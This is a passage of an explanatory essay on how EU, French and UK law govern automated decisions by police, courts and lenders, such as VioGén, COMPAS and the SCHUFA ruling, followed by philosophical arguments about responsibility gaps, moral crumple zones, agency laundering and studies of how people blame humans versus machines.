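Article 11 is stricter about when authorities may automate, because a suspect can't authorise an automated decision by consent or contract. But the directive is weaker on explanations. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling interprets a right to information that isn't in the directive's list of access rights, so a prisoner couldn't simply rely on the ruling to demand an explanation of his risk score.

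However, both articles concern decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a court could reasonably apply the SCHUFA reasoning to those words in Article 11. That reasoning could plausibly cover VioGén. Police accept about 95% of its ratings, though that figure may be old, and in 2021 the two lowest levels covered 87% of cases. Even if every change was to a rating at one of those levels, police would have raised only about 6% of those ratings (5 / 87) and left 94% as they were, which is close to the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment. A low rating also affects a woman significantly, since it determines whether officers patrol near her home.

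Two differences between VioGén and SCHUFA call for caution in comparing them. First, a police officer chooses the answers on VioGén's form, so human judgement enters before the calculation, while SCHUFA calculated its score automatically from data. Second, the Spanish state both runs the software and protects the women, so it can't say that another organisation holds the explanation. The information gap that worried the CJEU is therefore smaller, especially now that Spanish police must give a woman the main reasons for her rating.

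The case of Stefany González Escarramán fits the SCHUFA pattern more closely, because a judge cited the police's VioGén rating when he refused her a restraining order. One refusal doesn't show that judges draw strongly on VioGén, and this judge gave another reason too. But if judges refused orders to almost every woman with that rating, it would determine the outcome in much the same way as a low credit score.

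If Article 11 did apply, Spain could still use VioGén under a law with suitable safeguards. In practice, a woman would gain the right to have a person reconsider her rating. At present an officer may raise the rating, but a woman who disagrees with it depends on the officer to do so.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU also regulates the prediction itself. The AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses and attaches duties to others. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

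The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction by themselves. Police could not use software that picks out a man as a likely burglar only because he is young, in debt and living on a certain street. The same objection would apply to Burgess's "social types".

The ban does not cover AI that supports a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if the police have a suspect's fingerprints from a broken window, they may use AI to help evaluate the evidence against him.

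The word "solely" limits the ban just as it limits Article 22. A developer could add a person's criminal record to the profile and argue that the prediction no longer depends on profiling alone. This argument would be strong for COMPAS, because much of its risk score comes from past crimes and courts use COMPAS after a conviction. It would be weaker if the only recorded fact were an old arrest that led to no further action. The ban therefore protects people with no link to a crime much better than it protects defendants, most of whom have some record or a current charge.

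Tools that the ban does not cover can still be "high-risk", a category that brings duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The category includes AI that police use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending when the assessment is not based solely on profiling. It also includes AI that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is close to what VioGén does.

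Some of the simplest tools may fall outside the Act. The Act defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. MiDAS, which used fixed fraud rules, would probably not count as AI. VioGén is harder to classify, because its developers derived indicators from data but fixed the weights and doubled some of them by hand. A woman whom the police leave unprotected has the same complaint whether the software inferred its rule or an official wrote it. The data protection rules are more useful here because they apply to any automated processing of personal data.

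### Human oversight, postponed

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

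Oversight under the Act requires more than a signature at the end of a process. An examiner in Michigan who had to follow the fraud rules would not have had the authority to oversee them. Oversight of VioGén would also be open to question, because officers can raise a rating but never lower it. Spain could defend that limit as a precaution against leaving women unprotected, and the Act allows oversight to vary with the risk and the setting.

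Lack of time is a larger difficulty, because an officer with more than 100 women to look after may understand automation bias well and still accept the next rating. Oversight costs money, as patrols do. A government can comply on paper by training its staff and giving them an override button without reducing their caseloads. Kentucky's judges show a different problem, since they were free to override the recommendations but did so unevenly for black and white defendants. Authorities would need to record how often staff depart from a score, and what happens afterwards, to find out whether the oversight improves anything.

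These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, migration and law enforcement, as the German news site Netzpolitik reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and it took effect in July. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains that supporters wanted the delay partly because the technical standards and guidance that companies needed were late. In the meantime, police forces can keep using such tools without the Act's duty of human oversight.

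### How far judges may rely on software

The AI Act's high-risk list has a separate entry for courts, covering AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Under the preamble, AI may give such help, but the final decision must remain a human activity. This is consistent with a program finding earlier rulings for a judge to read, but not with it issuing the sentence.

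France has gone further in its data protection law of 1978, as later amended. Article 47 provides that a court decision involving an assessment of someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The French text has no word like "solely" for court decisions, so if a French judge named a risk score among his reasons, as Judge Horne did, the legality of the decision would be doubtful even if he listed others. An appeal court would still face the problem Wisconsin's justices faced, because a judge can read a score and leave it out of the judgment.

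The French rule applies only to having a machine evaluate someone's personality, so it would not stop a court from using a program to calculate interest on an unpaid debt. France also limits predictive justice in its other sense, the forecasting of court rulings. Since 2019, it has prohibited people from reusing judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict how those judges work. A lawyer may still study how French courts usually decide a type of case, but may not build a profile of the judge who will hear it.

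That second limit makes research like Albright's on Kentucky's judges harder, because nobody may compare individual judges. French lawmakers had reason to fear that lawyers would shop for favourable judges and put pressure on harsh ones. But the ban protects judges from scrutiny as well as profiling, and courts that use risk scores particularly need that scrutiny.

### Britain replaces the ban

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after it left the EU, but has now replaced it through section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change came into force on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to decisions taken before that date. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts it among the most significant departures from the GDPR since Brexit. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general ban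 with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

The old restriction survives only for significant decisions based entirely or partly on "special category" data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. This category includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not criminal convictions. A formula like the Public Safety Assessment would therefore avoid the stricter rule, though its prediction could determine whether someone goes home or is held in jail.

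The same section rewrote the corresponding rules for the police. In both settings, people keep a right to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene, although the police can sometimes withhold these safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. This wording addresses the employee who merely signs the letter, but "meaningfully" is as open to dispute as "strongly". The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, as Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) reports.

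There is a reasonable case for permitting automated decisions with safeguards. Some of these decisions help people, such as a quick release after a minor arrest, and a general ban can deter authorities from trying them. But the safeguards rely on the affected person to act. Michigan's claimants had a right of appeal, which did little for those who never saw the notices. A right to contest a decision only helps people who know about it and have time to fight it, whereas a ban makes the organisation justify automation before it starts.

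### The EU's proposal for Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes to Article 22 would recast the ban as a statement of when automated decisions are allowed, and would loosen the exception for contracts. A lender that could have an employee assess a loan may now find it hard to argue that automation is "necessary". Under the proposal, the lender could automate the decision even if an employee could make it.

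EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply by building its business around it. The concern is reasonable, since a lender with no loan officers could easily show that it needs a computer to decide. The proposal's main limit is that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but the company doesn't have to consider a human alternative. However, someone applying online for a €10 phone contract may prefer an immediate answer to a wait of several days, and would keep the right to contest a refusal.

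EU governments, negotiating through the Council, have wavered on the changes to Article 22. Their first draft, in early 2026, appeared to drop them, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble appears to keep the sentence that a human's ability to make a decision does not rule out automating it. If that sentence survives, the ban would remain in name, but its exception for contracts would be wider.

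The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Netzpolitik's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. In October, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 proposed amendments, according to Netzpolitik's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Netzpolitik expects the Parliament to settle its position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Council and the Parliament must then agree on a common text, so the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

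The May draft also provides for matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive once the new regulation is adopted. The looser test for contracts would have no obvious place there, since the directive's Article 11 has no contract exception. A change from a ban to a list of permitted uses would be easier to copy, and it would affect people who can't choose to deal with a different authority.

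## Arguments about responsibility when no person decided

A court can settle who legally made a decision, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's scores, without settling whether anyone deserves blame for the result. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for the results some machines produce. The paper appeared in what the lecturer John Danaher calls "an obscure journal", but researchers now debate it widely, according to The Irish Times (2023).

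### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The owner can control the machine because the manual describes what it will do, so she is responsible for how she uses it. If the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

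Machines that go on learning after delivery don't fit this scheme. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers can neither predict nor control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its users can't do so either, because no manual describes what it will learn, and they often lack the information or the time to supervise it.
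4. When such a machine causes harm through something it has learned, it may therefore be unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer never programmed the lifts to do that, and better engineering would not have prevented every such mistake, because the system learns by trying things that sometimes fail. Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

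The argument applies to few of the systems that courts and police use. VioGén, MiDAS and the Public Safety Assessment apply rules that people set in advance, and none of them learns in use. Uber's engineers may not have been able to predict how their test car would label Elaine Herzberg, but they wrote the rule that discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed.

### The choice to use the machine

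A person can lack control at the moment of harm and still be to blame for something he did earlier. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. He may be too drunk to steer when it hits the rocks, but he chose to drink while he was in charge of the ship.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, make a similar reply to Matthias. Another of his examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Nobody taught it to gallop, but a company developed, marketed and sold a toy big and fast enough to knock a toddler over, and could have tested for that. On this view, the company has to answer for selling the toy, even if it could not have foreseen the gallop.

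Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers. But he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. It is hardly a separate point for the person the machine has hurt, since the sale exposed him to the danger.

Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing how often a machine goes wrong doesn't guarantee that it will work on a given day. This demands more foresight than responsibility requires. In an invented example, tests show that the lifts leave somebody waiting for more than 20 minutes once in every 100,000 calls, and people in the tower make 5,000 calls a day. The manufacturer can't tell who will be left waiting, but it can expect this to happen once every 20 days on average. It can then decide whether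 that is acceptable, or add a fixed rule that a lift must answer every call within ten minutes. Similarly, we blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking a risk, even though he doesn't know whether a child will step out.

The same objection applies to Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't to blame for the distress a false alarm causes a healthy patient, and that seems right. But the programmer can still explain why he chose that balance. Rubel and colleagues understand responsibility mainly as this duty to give one's reasons when others are entitled to ask for them. In this sense, the programmer is still responsible even if his reasons are good enough to clear him of blame.

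Some harms will remain that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. It may be right to blame nobody for them, but the same is true of some accidents that don't involve learning machines. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because his signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost. If learning machines make such accidents much more common, how to pay for them is a more pressing problem than whom to blame.

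### Liability and taking responsibility

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which weakens his legal argument. Under negligence law, liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and a company can fail to do that long before its machine acts. The maker of the robot pet would be negligent if it had skipped an obvious test with a toddler-sized dummy. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness. Trystan Goetze recounts in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers in the 1990s, by analogy with companies that make hazardous materials.

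Goetze thinks such rules are only a partial solution, because they determine who pays or is punished without giving anyone a sense of duty towards the people harmed. He compares developers with the parents of a child who breaks something. The parents didn't control the child and may not have foreseen the accident, but we expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze argues that the people who build an automated loan system, and the bank staff who run it, owe something similar to applicants it wrongly refuses, and that they should replace the system if they can't explain its decisions.

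The comparison is helpful because it separates putting things right from deserving blame. It is less convincing for a junior employee, who did not choose the loan system and can't replace it. A company also loses little by apologizing, so the duty needs some legal backing to change how the next system works.

### When the organisation is at fault

In large organisations, many people each contribute a little to a harm. Suppose a bank's data team passes on records without checking them because it expects the modelling team to do so. The modelling team expects branch staff to notice odd results, and branch staff assume that head office has tested everything. The bank then refuses hundreds of good applicants. Each employee made an understandable assumption, so it would be harsh to blame any of them for the whole result. But the bank failed to give one person the job of checking, although it could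 have done so.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be morally responsible in its own right. Rubel and colleagues lean towards the view that it can, since people resent companies as well as individuals, and companies act for reasons that they can be asked to defend. If that is wrong, and a group's responsibility is only the sum of its members' shares, those members still have to answer for the harm. Either way, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible just because no single employee controlled the outcome.

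But holding an organisation responsible can leave the individuals involved with nothing to pay. After *Bauserman*, the state of Michigan paid the settlement, and the officials who had approved the fraud rules paid nothing. An organisation can reduce this problem by assigning duties before it introduces the software. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes guidelines and a prototype tool called Vera, developed with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which help employers map who is responsible for each task and find tasks that nobody is responsible for.

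Another proposal is to hold the machine itself responsible. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) sets out five criteria for giving machines a purely legal responsibility. This might work for organising compensation if the law required each machine to have its own fund. Without one, a company could keep the profit and leave its machine with the debt. Matthias's view has since moved closer to that of his critics. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

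### Blame on the nearest person

Even when several people share responsibility, the blame may not fall on the right ones. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for one way this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can likewise absorb the blame and protect the system.

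Rubel and colleagues discuss her idea of the crumple zone alongside Ben Wagner's work on people who supervise a machine largely in name. Wagner asks whether they have enough time to decide, stay attentive despite the routine, and have the training to judge well. If not, their presence gives the impression of human control when they have little. Software can't deserve blame, so a crumple zone really benefits the people who designed the job.

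This account only partly fits the Tempe crash, because Uber's operator deserved some of the blame. It better explains why Uber itself received so little of that blame.

### Hiding a choice behind a system

Elish's idea applies even if nobody arranged for the blame to fall where it does. Rubel and colleagues describe a more active evasion, which they call "agency laundering" by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of the staff who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she says the committee decided.

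The example has the five features that Rubel and colleagues use to define agency laundering. The head is responsible for the curriculum. She gives a committee a part in the decision and presents the committee as neutral. This hides how much of the result was her doing, so she never has to give her real reasons. Delegation alone isn't laundering. If she had appointed the committee because she believed that staff should govern the department together, she could honestly give that as her reason, even if she had known how the vote would go.

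Software can take the committee's place. Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers and dismiss them. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, and so avoided explaining why it dismissed people over something they largely did not control. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies found teachers had only a marginal effect on the test scores that such programs use. The teachers also couldn't check their scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them.

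Rubel and colleagues find no laundering in *State v. Loomis*, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges to give their own reasons. They acknowledge that a judge might think of those reasons afterwards, but point out that this would be the reverse of laundering, because the judge's reasons would hide the influence of COMPAS.

A company can also launder its agency by appealing to the responsibility gap. If the maker of the robot pet says that nobody is to blame because learning machines are unpredictable, it diverts attention from its decision to sell one for use around children, even if they really are unpredictable. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist and whether someone can launder agency unintentionally. The second question matters in public offices, where an official may sincerely believe that a score is neutral and so see no choice of his own to explain.

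### Between the designer and the user

It can also be unclear who is to blame even when nobody is being scapegoated or evading responsibility. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that designers and users have different kinds of moral knowledge, and that automation separates the two. Designers work from general principles, while users have what Aristotle called practical wisdom, a feel for exceptions that comes from dealing with real cases and can't be fully written down as rules.

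If users get out of practice at judging exceptions, the tool also becomes harder to correct. People who see their work mainly through the software's categories are less likely to notice when those categories no longer fit the cases, and those who do notice can seldom get the model changed. The designers never see the individual cases, so they may not hear about the problem.

Spanish police officers' reluctance to raise VioGén's ratings could come from a loss of skill, but heavy caseloads could explain it just as well. Nobody has measured whether officers have become worse at judging danger.

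Giving users more freedom to depart from the software would keep them in practice, but the software would then save less time. Bellenguez and colleagues also accept that users might use that freedom in ways the designers would consider wrong. Kentucky's judges did something like this when they made exceptions more often against black defendants.

The problem gets worse when the users are the general public. A navigation app may send thousands of drivers through a quiet street to save each of them two minutes. No driver has done anything wrong, and none can see the total effect, but the residents now live with heavy traffic. Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that society has to set limits on such tools collectively. Collective limits make sense for traffic, where the harm comes from many small choices added together, but they suit a fraud system like MiDAS less well, because a few identifiable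 people chose its rules.

### Whom people blame when a human and a car share control

Experiments can test whether people really do blame the nearest human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much blame each driver deserved and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death.

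In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who swerved, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. In these stories, participants blamed humans more than machines. The table shows the estimated difference in blame in each of the five studies.

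| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame on the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

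The gap arose mainly because participants judged the machine less harshly when a human was involved. In the first study, machines scored 68 when they filled both driver roles. With a human as the second driver, the machine's score fell to 57 for the same mistake. In the second study, a fully automated car with no human driver scored 76.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to compensate. The studies show that the effect exists, but they support this prediction less strongly. In the most representative sample, of 2,000 people, the difference was 2.6 points out of 100, which is clearly more than chance but may be too small to matter in a courtroom. The participants also read a short story about imaginary people, whereas jurors hear evidence about a company's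 choices. The Key Largo jury put twice as much fault on George McGee as on Tesla, which matches the direction of the results, but it still held the company partly responsible.

People who blame a car may want to punish the company behind it, or they may mean only that the car caused the death, as someone might blame a forest fire for destroying a house. Awad and colleagues could not tell which meaning people intended. A lower rating for the machine could therefore reflect a reasonable belief that machines don't deserve blame. Even so, the manufacturer would get off too lightly if people forgot to ask about the company.

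People are not always lenient towards machines. When a human was driving safely and the car wrongly took over, participants blamed the car more than the human. Awad and colleagues warn that such crashes could turn the public against safety systems that intervene in a person's driving. Later research also goes beyond shared control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* deals with human responsibility for accidents in fully automated vehicles. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that in experiments on bail, people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges.

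### Whether explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that some explanations of a program's decisions could make responsibility harder to trace to the people who built it, contrary to what many supporters of explainable software hope. They are concerned with explanations that the program produces after the decision, such as the fact that counted most or a change that would have led to a different result. These explanations may not accurately describe how the program works. An interpretable system, by contrast, uses a calculation that people can follow directly, like the Public Safety Assessment's table of points.

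An explanation can make a program seem to have reasons of its own, and people tend to blame those who act for bad reasons. An explanation can also make the person affected seem to be in control. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application from a woman who doesn't own a house, with the explanation that it would have approved the loan if she had owned one to offer as security. This sounds like advice, so a reader might think she could have avoided the refusal, even though she had no house and no say in how much weight the bank gave to owning one.

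Lima and colleagues mostly have in mind people like this woman, who are subject to the software's decisions. They leave the staff who use it largely to future research, but suggest that these users may be blamed in place of designers because they are closer to the harm. The worry easily extends to a caseworker who receives an explanation with every score and approves the result, since the caseworker appears to have understood it and agreed.

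Blaming her would be fair if the explanation was accurate and she had the time and authority to reject the score. Otherwise, the explanation made her look better informed than she was. Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for working with such a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to question it. They add that employees are usually still responsible for the final decision, even though their managers chose the software.

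So far this is more an argument than a finding. Lima and colleagues draw on experiments about blame and trust in software, but they did not test whether people blame someone different when the same harmful decision comes with an explanation. The effect probably depends on what the explanation contains. If Michigan's notices had told claimants that the agency had averaged their wages over 13 weeks, many would have seen that the mistake was the agency's.

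Lima and colleagues recommend using interpretable systems where possible and testing any explanations on the people who will receive them. They also want organisations to record the human choices behind a system, starting with the decision to commission it. The woman the bank refused could use these records to find out who decided that applicants needed a house, and ask them why.
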